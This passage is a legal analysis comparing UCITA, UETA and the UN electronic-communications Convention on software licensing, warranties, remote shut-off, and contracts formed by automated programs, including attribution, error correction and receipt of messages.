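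Ring wrote that UCITA was not intended to contradict federal intellectual property law, and section 501.5 makes provisions unenforceable if federal law preempts them. Kaner (2000) points out in *Software Engineering and UCITA* that this section only restates the constitutional rule that federal law prevails. A customer would still have to go to court to learn whether a particular ban on resale conflicts with copyright law.

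### Warranties, remedies and known defects

Section 504.3 of the Code of Virginia's *Warranties* (2000) gives the end user an implied warranty that a program is fit for the ordinary purposes of such programs. Section 504.6 lets the publisher remove that warranty with words such as "as is". The law on sales of goods also allows disclaimers, but according to Kaner, courts had consistently refused to enforce those that the buyer first saw after the sale. UCITA allows these later disclaimers. A buyer whose new tax program miscalculates cannot rely on the implied warranty if the licence she clicked through at installation contained a proper disclaimer.

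Ring's claim that UCITA added implied warranties is true of contracts that the common law governed, such as some custom programming contracts, but it describes the mass market poorly, because most courts already applied Article 2 and its implied warranty there.

Sales demonstrations also created weaker warranties for software than for goods. Under section 504.2, a demonstration creates a warranty only if it shows a final product, and the delivered program need only "reasonably conform" to it. A publisher that shows a preview version at a trade show therefore makes no warranty by demonstration, even if the audience thinks it is watching the finished program. Since 2004, under section 504.10, the main implied warranties have not applied to people who distribute programs without seeking a profit, which helps volunteers who write free software.

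The act also let publishers limit their liability. Suppose an accounting program corrupts a firm's records and the firm spends $20,000 restoring them. The licence promises only a replacement disc, which has the same fault. Section 508.3, in the Code of Virginia's *Contractual modification of remedy* (2000), lets the firm pursue other remedies because the promised one has failed. But if the licence excludes damages for lost data and expressly makes that exclusion independent of the replacement promise, the firm still cannot recover the $20,000 unless the exclusion is unconscionable. Under Article 2, Braucher says, a consumer in this position could usually recover such losses. Section 508.3 presumes, however, that an exclusion is unconscionable if it covers personal injury from a program inside consumer goods.

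UCITA also narrowed business customers' right to reject software. Under Article 2, a buyer may reject goods for any failure to match the contract that she finds during a short inspection period. UCITA kept this rule for mass-market software but dropped it for most business software, so a business had to prove a material breach. Under section 701 of the uniform text, a breach was material if the contract said so. The publisher normally wrote the contract, so it could define minor breaches by the customer as material without giving the customer the same right.

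UCITA did not require publishers to disclose defects they knew about. Kaner wrote that publishers find a large share of the defects in mass-market programs, often the vast majority, before release and choose not to fix them. He and several software engineers proposed making publishers liable for known defects they had not disclosed. In return, publishers would owe no consequential damages, such as the cost of lost data, for defects they had not known about or had listed in the documentation. Liability for known defects in mass-market products could also be limited to out-of-pocket losses of perhaps $500 per customer. The committee rejected these proposals.

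The drafters answered that concealing a serious defect is a matter for fraud law, which UCITA left alone. Kaner replied that a seller who says nothing about a fault may not have committed fraud. Virginia's section 501.16 now confirms that unfair competition laws on failure to disclose defects still apply, but it creates no new duty to disclose.

A customer could still win in court. *Damages under the Virginia Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2009), in *The Journal of the Virginia Trial Lawyers Association*, covers the first case decided under Virginia's act. Blue Line Media had hired Redmon Group to build an employment website, and the project ran far over its budget and timeline. In December 2008 an Alexandria jury awarded Blue Line $1.14 million. Because Blue Line had commissioned a custom website, its case offers little evidence of how a consumer with a standard licence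 would fare.

### The choice of law and court

Section 501.9 lets the parties choose the law that governs their contract, and section 501.10 lets them choose the only court that may hear a dispute. In a standard licence the publisher makes both choices. A consumer in Richmond might have to sue over a $50 program in Seattle, which would cost far more than $50.

The Code of Virginia limits contractual choices of law and court. In a consumer contract, choosing another state's law cannot override protections that Virginia law makes mandatory. A court may also refuse to enforce a choice of court that is "unreasonable or unjust". The uniform text, which Braucher criticised, used "and" instead of "or", so an unjust choice stood unless it was also unreasonable. The official comments suggested that only a choice with no commercial purpose would fail that test, and a publisher can nearly always cite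 its own convenience as a purpose.

### Remote shut-off

In law, self-help means enforcing a right without going to court. A software company uses electronic self-help when it remotely shuts down a customer's program after cancelling the licence for breach. Section 816 of the uniform text regulated this practice. In 2000 the ULC added a ban on it for mass-market licences, which appears in section 508.16 of Virginia's act.

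Other customers get procedural safeguards under the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* (2000). Suppose a trucking company licenses a custom dispatch program and the developer believes the company has broken the licence. The developer may shut the program down only if the company separately agreed to a shut-off term, in addition to agreeing to the licence as a whole. The developer must then notify a person the company has named, describe the breach and wait 45 days. It may not shut the program down if it has reason to know that doing so would seriously harm public health or safety, which would probably protect an ambulance service. If it breaks these rules, it may owe damages that the licence excludes.

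Braucher thought publishers might avoid the mass-market ban through section 605, which covers automatic restraints, meaning code that prevents use beyond what the contract allows. She suggested that a car dealer could license the software in a car by the week and disable the car if the customer did not pay for the next one. Virginia partly addressed this problem in 2001. Section 506.5, in the Code of Virginia's *Electronic regulation of performance* (2000), no longer lets a publisher use a restraint to enforce a remedy for breach, and it applies the mass-market ban to any deliberate act of that kind. A timer that stops a program when its licence term ends is still lawful in the mass market, because it operates whether or not anyone has broken the contract, so the weekly car licence might still be allowed. The section does not authorise a restraint that locks customers out of their own data,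 but a publisher that follows the rules is not liable for losses the restraint causes.

Kaner objected to shut-off codes on security grounds. If a publisher can disable a program with a message, a former employee or a hacker who learns the code can disable it too. The act's remedies for wrongful shut-off probably would not cover that case.

Participants in the drafting meetings had defended self-help as essential for small software firms that cannot afford a lawsuit. But the Independent Computer Consultants Association, the only group at the meetings that represented only small firms, asked the ULC to ban it. The association proposed that developers instead seek a court order to stop the customer's use and recover their legal fees if they won. The drafting committee rejected this, so the argument that small developers need self-help looks weak.

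### Other goods, and the work of definitions

UCITA's reach depended on its definition of a computer. Section 501.2 defines a computer as any electronic device that takes in digital or similar data and follows instructions to process it. A pocket calculator, a camera and the controls of a microwave oven seem to fit.

Section 104 of the uniform text, known as the opt-in clause, let a seller that supplied software with its goods use the contract to bring the goods under UCITA too, provided the software was a "material" part of the deal. A customer might buy a computer from a seller that had opted in, find the terms in the box, dislike them and want her money back. Braucher pointed out that the act defined a "return" as a return of the software only, so the customer could be left with a computer and no operating system. Several computer makers supported the act, and Kaner lists the car maker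 DaimlerChrysler among the signers of a letter in its favour. Virginia repealed its opt-in section in 2004.

The drafters put some of the limits on these definitions in the official comments, the notes that accompany a uniform act. One comment told courts to use common sense about what a computer is, though it also said that a car might contain several. Another said that a paper document was not "computer information" merely because somebody could scan it, although the act's definition was broad enough that it might have included such a document. But legislatures do not enact comments. Courts may find them persuasive, and Braucher notes that many states don't print them with the statute. A customer who relied on one of these limits would need a judge who had read the comment and agreed with it, while the seller could rely on the statute itself.

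Comments could also widen the act. The comment on "material" said that software needed only "some significance" in the deal and urged courts to interpret the requirement liberally to enable agreements. It had no more legal force than the other comments, but it supported a statute that was already broad.

Other definitions settled disputes in advance. Under section 501.2, a term can qualify as conspicuous if it appears in a contrasting colour, and Braucher feared that yellow type on a white background would qualify. Like UETA, UCITA treated an electronic notice as received once it reached the recipient's system. Kaner cites a newspaper estimate that 15 to 30 per cent of the email AOL received was junk. A customer who filtered out junk could lose a legal notice too and still be bound by it.

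### The defenders' case

Ring and Nimmer defended these rules on grounds of certainty, freedom of contract and the nature of software. Their argument from certainty was stronger than most critics admitted. Nimmer's *Through the Looking Glass* describes contract law as "heterogeneous clusters" of cases and statutes for different relationships, and criticises people who study only the rules on sales of goods. Late terms were already part of contract law. In *Hill v. Gateway 2000* (1997), a federal appeals court enforced an arbitration clause a computer seller had put in the box, and other courts read the case as approving late terms in general. UCITA added a refund right and reimbursement of the customer's costs, so a customer could be better off under it than in a court that followed *Hill*.

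But *Hill* was controversial, and the committee revising Article 2 for goods repeatedly refused to adopt it. UCITA would have written one side of an unresolved dispute into law. Braucher predicted that the act would take decades of litigation to clarify, but little litigation followed in Virginia, where the first case was decided more than seven years after the act took effect. The small number of cases doesn't prove that UCITA brought certainty, because lawyers often excluded it from their contracts.

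The argument from freedom of contract works well for a bank and a software supplier that negotiate through lawyers. Section 501.15 lets them change almost any rule in the act. The argument works less well for a licence on an installation screen, because the vendor writes all the terms and only the vendor has much freedom to vary the rules. Geoffrey Hazard, then director of the ALI, told the drafting committee in May 1998 that non-negotiable terms presented after a sale were far from any voluntary assumption of obligations.

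The defenders could reply that section 501.15 also lists protections that no contract can remove, including the rules on unconscionable terms, mass-market licences and remote shut-off. Braucher complained in 2000 that a licence could waive the customer's right to end a mass-market contract after a change in a material term. Virginia's list now includes the section that contains this right, but it still does not protect the customer's right to refuse mass-market software that fails to match the contract.

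The third argument was that software cannot be perfect. Ring and Nimmer wrote that perfection was "a goal or aspiration not presently attainable" except at a cost that would close thousands of small companies. An American Bar Association task force had recommended ending the buyer's right to reject software for any defect, since almost every program had minor bugs. Hardly anyone disputed the premise, and Kaner agreed that no amount of testing can prove a program free of defects.

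Critics of UCITA argued that software quality could improve. Watts Humphrey, a former IBM vice president who wrote about software quality, showed the committee data on large programs that new development methods had made nearly free of defects. Stephen Cross, who directed the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre set up by the US Department of Defense, warned the ULC that the draft assumed quality would never improve, and that the draft would weaken the market pressure to improve it.

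The premise also did not justify protecting publishers that hid faults they had already found. Under the proposed rule, a publisher with 100,000 customers might have faced $50 million in liability, at $500 each, but it could have avoided this by listing the known faults in the manual.

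## What did UCITA and UETA say about contracts made by programs?

Most of UCITA's licence rules concern a customer who sees a screen and clicks on it, but a smaller group of sections covers deals in which a program acts for one or both sides. UETA covers these deals more briefly. Stephen Chow, the commissioner who doubted that software needed its own article, sat on both drafting committees, and UETA lists UCITA among the sources of its definitions. The two texts still differ in ways that can decide which side loses money when something goes wrong.

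The uniform text of UETA excludes any transaction that UCITA governs. In a state with both acts, UCITA would apply when a company's computer renews a software licence, and UETA would apply when the same computer reorders printer paper.

UETA's drafters kept it brief deliberately. Winn and Pullen (1999), in *Despatches from the Front*, report that the act's scope was one of the most disputed questions its committee faced. The committee settled on a "procedural" law that would apply on top of existing contract law and change it as little as possible. It removed early drafts' provisions on forming contracts electronically because they were inconsistent with that plan. For contracts made by programs, it kept section 14, which is three sentences long.

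| Subject | UCITA | Virginia's UCITA | UETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of electronic agent | 102 | 501.2 | 2 |
| Agreement to deal electronically | None | None | 5 |
| Contracts formed by programs | 206 | 502.6 | 14 |
| When a program can review terms | 112, later 113 | 501.12, 501.13:1 | None |
| Whose act it is | 107, 213 | 501.7, 502.13 | 9 |
| Errors | 206, 214 | 502.6, 502.14 | 10 |
| Receipt of messages | 215 | 502.15 | 15 |

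### The definition of an electronic agent

UCITA and UETA define "electronic agent" similarly. UCITA, in the wording of the Code of Virginia, defines it as a program or other automated means that acts "on the person's behalf" and "without review or action by an individual at the time of the action". UETA omits "on the person's behalf" and "at the time of the action", and adds "in whole or in part".

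The differences should rarely change a result. For example, a purchasing clerk might review the previous day's automatic orders each morning. Under UCITA, the ordering program is an electronic agent because nobody reviewed the orders when they went out. UETA probably gives the same result, because it defines an automated transaction as one where, on at least one side, nobody reviews the records "in the ordinary course" of making the contract, and the clerk reviews the orders only after the contract exists. If an employee of the supplier approves each order by hand, only the buyer's side is automated, but the whole transaction still meets UETA's definition.

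A broad definition helps whichever party wants to enforce a deal. In 1999 that was often a company with a website, but the definition also stops the company from disowning its website's sales.

Neither act made the program a legal agent, despite the term "electronic agent". Fischer's *Computers as Agents* had proposed treating programs more like legal agents in the sale-of-goods article. UETA's drafters treated the program as a tool, but added that courts could adapt the definition if programs ever became able to act autonomously.

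Unlike UCITA, UETA applies only if each party has agreed to deal electronically, though section 5 lets a court infer the agreement from conduct. According to the comments of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, ordering from an online bookshop is enough to show agreement. Handing out a business card with an email address may be enough for the business named on it. A clause in the fine print on page three of a paper form probably isn't, if the buyer has never dealt with the seller electronically. *Maryland Commercial Law Section 21-104* goes further and restricts such clauses in standard forms, but exempts a separate, optional agreement whose main purpose is to authorise electronic dealing.

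This threshold mainly protects people who still do business on paper. It gives little protection to a company that runs an ordering program, because the company could hardly claim that it never meant to deal electronically.

### Contracts between two programs

Under section 14 of UETA, two parties' programs can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A company therefore cannot argue that it never agreed merely because no employee saw the order. But the statute uses the word "may", so ordinary contract law still determines whether the messages amounted to an offer and an acceptance.

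Section 206 of UCITA has a firmer rule that programs form a contract if they engage in "operations that under the circumstances indicate acceptance of an offer". A court may then grant "appropriate relief" if the operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like".

Suppose a fault makes a publisher's server list a $400 licence at $4, and a retailer's purchasing program orders 500 of them. The publisher would receive $198,000 less than at its normal price. Under UCITA, it has a contract and must ask a court for relief. The act does not define "electronic mistake", and the court may refuse, cancel the sale or perhaps choose an outcome in between. In a state with only UETA, the publisher would rely on the ordinary law of mistake. UETA's comments cite the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the ALI's summary of contract law. Under the Restatement, a party that made a mistake can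 sometimes get out of the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake.

That test is hard to apply here because nobody at the retailer looked at the price. A court would have to decide whether a company has reason to know whatever its program received, and neither act settles that question. UCITA's relief clause at least allows a judge to grant relief despite the contract. This helps the party whose program malfunctioned, but gives less certainty to the retailer, which may already have resold the licences.

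UCITA also has rules on how a program can accept terms, which UETA lacks. Under section 112, a program "manifests assent" to terms if it had an opportunity to review them and then carried out operations that indicate acceptance. It had that opportunity only if the terms arrived in a form that would let "a reasonably configured electronic agent" react to them. The ULC first put this opportunity-to-review test in section 112 and later moved it to section 113.

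The retailer's program might read the price, quantity and delivery date from fixed fields. If the publisher added a liability cap in a page of prose, an ordinary purchasing program of 2000 could not have reacted to it, so the program's order would not count as assent to the cap. A court would fill the gap from trade custom and the parties' past dealings. But if the publisher put the cap in a standard field that most such programs could read, the cap would apply even if the retailer's program ignored the field, because a program's user bears the risk that it is unusually crude.

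This division is sensible, and arguably the best idea in either act. Its weakness is that the meaning of "reasonably configured" will change every few years, so each dispute may need expert evidence. The section lets trading partners avoid that by agreeing on their own standards for future transactions, but it also lets a large seller write a looser standard into a first contract and apply it to all later ones.

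The UCITA Standby Committee's *Agenda* (2001) lists a proposal from AFFECT, the coalition opposing UCITA, to delete section 112. The drafters replied that deletion would remove guidance that businesses needed and lead to more lawsuits. AFFECT was probably targeting the rule on clicks by people, since most of the complaints were about that rule, but its amendment would also have removed the rule on programs.

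### Contracts between a program and a person

Under both acts, a person can make a contract with a program by freely taking a step that he has reason to know will complete the deal. Under section 206(b) of UCITA, he can also make one by an action that indicates acceptance, "regardless of other expressions" to which he has reason to know the program cannot react.

A woman buying a design program online types "I accept only if I can return it within 60 days" into the box for delivery notes, then clicks "buy". Under the Code of Virginia, section 502.6, she has a contract without that condition if she had reason to know that the site could not react to what she typed. Under UETA her click can also form a contract, but state contract law decides what happens to the condition. She could argue that she made a counter-offer and the seller accepted it by delivering. The seller would answer that no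 reasonable buyer expects a web form to negotiate. The seller would probably win, but UETA does not guarantee it.

UCITA's rule has a good reason behind it, since without it a customer could type "price: $1" into the same box and demand the program for a dollar. But the rule looks lopsided beside section 208, because it frees the site's owner from any term its program could not read, while section 208 binds a customer who clicks "I agree" to terms she merely did not read.

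Section 206 is worded neutrally between buyers and sellers. If a shopper sends a program to deal with a human sales clerk, the clerk's added terms do not become part of the contract. In 1999, though, sellers ran the programs and customers dealt with them, so the rule mostly helped sellers.

The larger difference is in how the two laws determine a contract's terms. UCITA applies sections 208 and 209, its rules on standard licences, which allow terms to arrive after payment. UETA leaves the terms to "the substantive law applicable to it". A click can therefore be a valid signature under UETA, but other law determines whether the clause on page twelve applies. Sellers keep their advantage in states whose courts accept terms that arrive in the box, while buyers keep theirs where courts treat late terms as mere proposals.

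This silence mattered because it left consumer law in place. Some state laws require a buyer to sign or initial a particular term so that she notices it. Kaner complained in *E-Commerce Provisions in the UCITA and UETA* that the drafts of early 1999 let an electronic signature replace an ink one without preserving the purpose of these laws. The final comments to UETA partly address this complaint. Under them, a seller may collect the initials electronically but must still collect them separately, and rules on type size and prominent display continue to apply.

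One UETA rule can make a seller's terms unenforceable. Under section 8, a sender that prevents the recipient from storing or printing a record cannot enforce that record against the recipient, and no contract can waive this rule. By Kaner's account, a lobbyist for software publishers argued emphatically at a UCITA drafting meeting in February 1999 that showing the customer the contract once should be enough.

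UETA's restraint had a drawback for sellers. A company selling in fifty states knew from the act that its online contracts were not invalid for being electronic, but it still had to check each state's law to find out which of its terms were enforceable. UCITA was meant to solve that problem for software.

### Whose act is it?

Under section 107 of UCITA, a person who uses an electronic agent "that he has selected" to make an agreement is "bound by the operations of the electronic agent", even if nobody knew what it was doing. UETA reaches a similar result less directly. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the comments explain that a person's acts include those of her electronic agent. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from ascribing an order to a machine.

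The difference in wording may matter. Say a hotel chain sets up a program to renew four software licences, and a settings error makes it order 40. Under section 107 of UCITA, the chain is bound by the order unless it can find an exception. Under UETA, the order is the chain's act, but its effect depends on "the context and surrounding circumstances" (section 9). A judge could hold the chain to all 40 licences under either act, but UETA gives the chain more room to argue that the supplier, which had renewed four licences every year, should have asked about the order.

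UCITA's rule covers only programs that a person has "selected", a word the act does not define. A company that buys an ordering program and sets its limits has clearly selected it. The case is less clear for a family whose new printer comes with a feature, already switched on, that buys software upgrades from the manufacturer. The family chose the printer but may never have known about the feature. A court could read "selected" either way, and the manufacturer would have good reason to argue that buying the printer was enough.

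The same word also raises the question of who within a company did the selecting. A commenter, Wolfson, asked the drafters to add that UCITA did not displace agency law, which determines who can commit a company. The UCITA Standby Committee answered that this was already true but that stating it directly might be a useful clarification. Virginia's section 501.16 preserves the law of "principal and agent" unless the act displaces it. A company could therefore argue that the trainee who set up a purchasing program had no authority to do so. The argument would fail if the supplier reasonably believed that the trainee had that authority.

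Kaner analyzed how the February 1999 draft of UCITA would have treated someone whose digital signature key a criminal had stolen, for instance through a virus or a repair technician who copied her disk. If she and a seller had agreed to use the key for identification, orders signed with it would have been treated as hers unless she proved that the thief had not obtained the key from anyone she had trusted with it or from any source under her control. That would have been hard to prove if the police never caught the thief.

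The drafters dropped this scheme. Under section 213 of the final act, the party attributing a message to someone has to prove the attribution. But UCITA kept a related rule in section 108, under which a record counts as signed "as a matter of law" when someone complies with a commercially reasonable security procedure that the parties adopted for signing records. The victim of a theft would then have to argue that the signature was valid but belonged to someone else.

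Under UETA, passwords and other security procedures are only evidence and create no presumption. According to Winn and Pullen, early drafts attached presumptions to the more secure technologies, but the committee removed them along with the provisions on contract formation.

The choice affects who has a reason to improve security. Kaner argued that the risk should fall on businesses that choose the procedure, because a customer cannot redesign a bank's or a software publisher's login system. A presumption against the customer gives the business, the only party that can fix the fault, less reason to do so. UETA's approach, which leaves each side to prove what it can, is better on this point, although, as Kaner noted, it does not place the risk on the business either.

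### Undoing a mistake

Both acts let some people cancel an order they made by accident on somebody else's website. Kaner thought such accidents were common. He cited Jakob Nielsen, a website design specialist, who told a conference in May 1999 that only about a fifth of internet users could fill in and submit a web form.

Section 214 of UCITA gives consumers a defence for an error in their electronic message if nobody provided "a reasonable method to detect and correct or avoid the error". On learning of the error, the consumer must promptly notify the other party and return the software or destroy all copies as instructed. She must also not have used the software, benefited from it or passed it on.

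Section 10 of UETA protects any individual, including one buying for a business, who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent that gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. When she learns of the error, she must promptly report it, state that she did not intend to be bound, and take reasonable steps to return or destroy what she received. She must not have used it or gained any value from it. The West Virginia Code's *Effect of change or error* enacts the section with these conditions unchanged.

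A dentist who wants one copy of a $90 appointment program for her practice might type 11 by mistake, and the site might take the $990 order without a confirmation screen. UCITA's defence would not cover her because she is not buying for personal or household use, so she would have to rely on the general law of mistake. Under UETA she could cancel. Kaner asked why UCITA's drafters had left out professionals like her, who mistype as often as anyone else.

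UETA is weaker in two other respects. As Kaner noticed, it requires "an opportunity" to correct the error, while UCITA requires a reasonable method. A site that hides its correction page three menus deep might satisfy UETA's wording. Under UETA's comments, mere access to an information product, or the ability to pass on copies, also counts as a benefit that defeats the right to cancel. If the dentist downloads the extra copies before she spots her mistake, she may be unable to cancel. Under UCITA, a download she never used should not count against her, because the drafters wrote their section for software and expected the consumer to have copies to return.

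Goods that lose value cause similar trouble under UETA. If a man orders ten boxes of cut flowers instead of one by mistake and notices three days after delivery, he cannot return the flowers in their original condition. By the reasoning in UETA's comments, he is still bound by the order.

Parties can change only some of Section 10's four paragraphs by agreement. Paragraph 1 applies when they have agreed on a security procedure to catch errors. Suppose a buyer and a supplier agree that the supplier's computer will repeat each order back for checking. The buyer orders 100 parts, the order arrives as 1,000, and the supplier's computer skips the check. The buyer can avoid the altered order because the check would have caught the error. The parties can agree to change this rule. Paragraph 2 contains the individual's right to cancel, and paragraph 3 leaves all other errors to the law of mistake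 and the parties' contract. Under paragraph 4, the parties cannot agree to change paragraphs 2 and 3.

Virginia's section 501.15 similarly protects UCITA's consumer defence from waiver. But its list of protected rules omits section 502.6, which lets a court grant relief when two programs make a contract by "electronic mistake". A supplier could therefore put a clause waiving that relief in its master agreement, subject to the general limits on unfair terms. Between businesses, then, UETA protects the law of mistake more firmly than UCITA protects its own relief clause, though UETA's section covers only errors in transmission between the parties.

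The two special rights protect people from their own mistakes when they use other people's systems. Paragraph 2 of UETA does not help a buyer whose own program orders the wrong quantity. The comments treat that as a system error, to be handled under paragraph 1 or the law of mistake. UCITA's definition is a little looser because it mentions "an information processing system" without specifying whose. A consumer could argue that it covers her own software, but the section seems to have been written with a seller's website in mind.

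A confirmation screen defeats both rights, so they cost a careful seller very little.

### Messages that nobody saw

Contracts between programs need a rule on when a message takes effect, because no person may be there to read it. Section 215 of UCITA made an electronic message effective when received "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". Maryland's act still has those words, as the copy at Justia shows. Virginia left them out and requires instead that the message be "properly addressed and received". The omission probably changes little, because Virginia kept the uniform definition of receipt, under which a notice counts as received once it exists, in readable form, in a system the recipient uses for such notices.

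For acceptances, UCITA replaced the common-law mailbox rule, under which a letter of acceptance takes effect when the sender mails it, with a rule that electronic messages take effect on receipt. The law firm Reed Smith (1999) told clients that UCITA directly contradicted the mailbox rule but had the same effect, because email arrives almost at once. The effect is the same for messages that arrive, but an acceptance that went missing could still make a contract under the mailbox rule and not under UCITA.

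Kaner objected that this rule would bind a customer to a legal notice even if his junk-mail filter deleted it, his email provider lost it after it arrived, or a virus corrupted it on his machine. He contrasted this with posted letters, where the law presumes delivery but lets the recipient prove that the letter never arrived.

Companies had the same problem on a larger scale. Many deleted junk mail as it arrived and inevitably lost some real messages with it. Kaner imagined a company lawyer who must either let the filters run and risk missing a notice or pay employees to read the junk. He also worried that the fine print of a licence could name the publisher's own email system, or even its website, as the place for notices. He reports that the Motion Picture Association raised the website example in a detailed brief about a year before the final vote, and that the drafters did not narrow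 the definition.

UETA shares the basic rule, and its section 15(e) provides, in almost the same words as UCITA, that no individual need be aware of the message. Maryland enacted both acts, and its *Commercial Law § 21-114* applies this rule to ordinary electronic transactions too. Kaner acknowledged that UETA's version had "similar problems".

UETA gives recipients somewhat more protection than UCITA, because the recipient must be "able to retrieve" the record. A message in a junk folder meets that test, but one that an email provider destroys before it reaches any mailbox probably doesn't. Under UCITA, if the parties have not agreed on a place for notices, the exception applies only if the sender knew that the recipient could not get at the message, which a sender will seldom know.

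The agreement requirement in section 5 of UETA also helps. UETA's comments describe a car maker that announces a recall on its website, relying on a clause in the paper sales contract under which buyers accept notices that way. The company cannot use UETA to validate the notice against a buyer who never visited the site. A software publisher that tried the same thing under UCITA would have had a better chance.

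In both acts the receipt rule favours the sender of a notice. In a software licence, that is usually the publisher, announcing a change of terms or a cancellation. But UETA's drafters wanted to stop people from avoiding a notice by leaving it on a server, and they compared such a recipient to someone who never opens his post. A rule that depended on human awareness would also fail when two programs trade with each other overnight.

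Kaner's alternative was narrower than his criticism suggests. He proposed that, at least in mass-market transactions, a message should count as received when the recipient acknowledges it, and that a sender who wanted more certainty could mail a letter. This would have left automatic ordering between companies unchanged. The drawback is that a customer could block a legitimate notice by ignoring it, although a letter would cost the sender little.

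North Carolina adopted a compromise when it enacted UETA. A message there still takes effect even if no one has read it, but the sender must have "a reasonable basis to believe that the record can be opened and read". NC Realtors' *Communicating acceptance of a contract by email* applies the rule to a house sale in which one estate agent emails an acceptance on a Friday and the other opens it on Saturday. The trade association advises its members that the acceptance arrived on Friday.

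## What did the United Nations texts add on automated contracts?

American uniform acts stop at the national border, so UETA does not help when a hotel in Singapore orders lamps through the website of a factory in Thailand. The two companies need a rule that both countries recognise. The UN Convention of 2005 supplies one for electronic messages about a contract between parties whose places of business are in different countries. According to UNCITRAL, the Convention applies when a court's choice-of-law rules point to the law of a member country, or when the parties have validly chosen it.

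### A treaty for businesses

Article 2 of UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007) excludes contracts made for personal, family or household purposes. According to the accompanying explanatory note by UNCITRAL's secretariat, an earlier UN treaty on the sale of goods also excluded consumers, but it still applied if the seller had no reason to know that the goods were for private use, because its drafters assumed that consumers seldom bought from abroad. The internet made that assumption unsafe, so UNCITRAL excluded consumers without exception.

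Shoppers therefore keep their national consumer laws and avoid rules designed for companies. But they don't get the Convention's right to withdraw a typing error, which they probably need more than professional buyers do.

Article 3 lets the parties exclude the Convention or change the effect of its provisions. They can do this without mentioning the Convention, simply by agreeing to contract terms that conflict with it. The Commission reasoned that businesses already solved the legal problems of electronic trade mostly through their contracts. The parties cannot use article 3 to escape a statute that requires, for example, a particular kind of signature. But a seller can probably use its standard terms to remove a buyer's right to withdraw a mistyped order, though UETA forbids this. That is reasonable between two large companies with lawyers, but a small importer that clicks through a foreign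 supplier's terms has hardly more say over them than a consumer would.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Article 12 serves the same purpose as UETA's section 14. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in what the programs did. The rule covers a program that deals with a person and two programs that deal with each other, even if employees handle some of the steps. Either party can rely on it to enforce the contract. Because the rule excludes only this one ground, a party can still raise any other objection, including fraud and mistake.

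Article 11 gives sellers some protection at an earlier stage. It treats a website that is open to everyone as only an invitation to make offers, unless the seller clearly indicates that it intends to be bound. If the factory's site lists a lamp at a tenth of its usual price, the hotel's order is an offer that the factory can turn down. But once the site's program has accepted the order, the factory cannot contest the contract merely because no employee saw the order.

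The Convention has no article on attribution, unlike UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which treated an automatic message as coming from the party that had programmed the system or had it programmed. UNCITRAL instead put the principle in the Convention's explanatory note, stating that such messages should count as "originating" from the company on whose behalf the system runs, and that article 12 gives a computer no rights or duties of its own.

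The preparatory papers cited in the note show why the drafters stopped there. They agreed that whoever has a computer programmed should in principle answer for its messages, but some argued for exceptions, for example when a system generates erroneous messages in a way its user could not reasonably have anticipated. A company's responsibility might also depend on how much control it had over the software. National laws could give different answers, so the drafters thought it too early for a uniform rule and left the matter to the courts. The note also mentions computers that might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions.

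The cautious drafting left suppliers with less certainty. An explanatory note does not bind a court, so a factory that receives a strange order from a hotel's purchasing program has to find an attribution rule in national law. The hotel keeps whatever defences that law allows.

### Missing terms and typing errors

A buyer may accept the conditions on a seller's website and later find that it has no copy of them. The Commission considered requiring sellers to supply the terms of electronic contracts, and supporters argued that this would benefit companies as well as consumers. It decided against this because no such duty existed for paper contracts, and it did not want different rules for electronic ones. It also saw no suitable penalty, because invalidating the contract would have been unprecedented in a text of this kind, and fines or damages were outside the scope of a commercial treaty.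 Article 13 therefore only preserves whatever duties national law imposes.

The argument about penalties is not very convincing, because UETA already imposed a mild one by barring enforcement of records that the recipient could not save. The Convention's silence favours the party that writes the terms and may hold the only copy.

Article 14 gives buyers more protection by letting them withdraw some mistaken entries. Suppose a clerk at the Singapore hotel types 500 lamps instead of 50, and the factory's site has no confirmation page. The hotel may withdraw the part of the order that contains the error, much as an individual could under UETA's section 10, if it tells the factory as soon as possible after learning of the mistake and has not used the lamps or received any material benefit from them. The right belongs to the hotel, for which the clerk was acting, so Article 14 protects businesses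 whose employees mistype.

The drafters thought that ordinary mistake law would often not protect such a buyer. In some legal systems, a party can get relief from its mistake only by showing that the other side knew or should have known of it, which is almost impossible when a program took the order.

During the drafting, some feared that buyers would invent typing errors to escape bad bargains, and proposed letting buyers correct an order but not withdraw it. The Commission chose withdrawal instead, because most legal systems let a mistaken party get out of a deal but do not replace it with a corrected one. The hotel therefore cannot insist on 50 lamps at the same price and will usually have to order again. A court can weigh the evidence and the buyer's credibility to decide whether an error was invented, and a seller can avoid the problem with a confirmation page.

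Article 14 covers only errors that people make. If the hotel's purchasing program orders 500 lamps by mistake, the article gives the hotel no remedy.

### The Convention's members

The Convention has 21 parties, according to UNCITRAL's status table. It entered into force only in March 2013, more than seven years after its adoption, with Singapore, Honduras and the Dominican Republic as its first members. Thailand, El Salvador and Iran joined most recently, all in 2025. UNCITRAL's *Iran ratifies the United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications* (2025) gives 1 May 2026 as the date the treaty took effect for Iran.

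Ten countries, including China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, signed the Convention between 2006 and 2008 but have never ratified it. No member of the European Union has joined, and neither have the United States, Japan, India or the United Kingdom. Russia has joined, but it applies the Convention only when the parties to a contract have agreed to it.

The Convention has influenced more countries than have joined it. When UNCITRAL adopted the 2024 Model Law, the Convention was in force in 18 countries, but by UNCITRAL's count, more than 30 had put its main rules into their own law. At least a dozen had therefore done so without joining. A country that enacts the rules itself can also apply them to domestic contracts, which the Convention does not cover.

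### A model law for unpredictable systems

In 2018 the Czech government proposed that UNCITRAL's staff follow legal developments on artificial intelligence and "smart contracts", which are programs that can carry out a deal automatically. The Commission put automated contracting on its work programme in 2021. One of its working groups spent three sessions on the subject in 2022 and 2023, and the Commission adopted the Model Law by consensus on 11 July 2024. The text has ten short articles, which add to a country's contract law and its statute on electronic transactions without replacing either.

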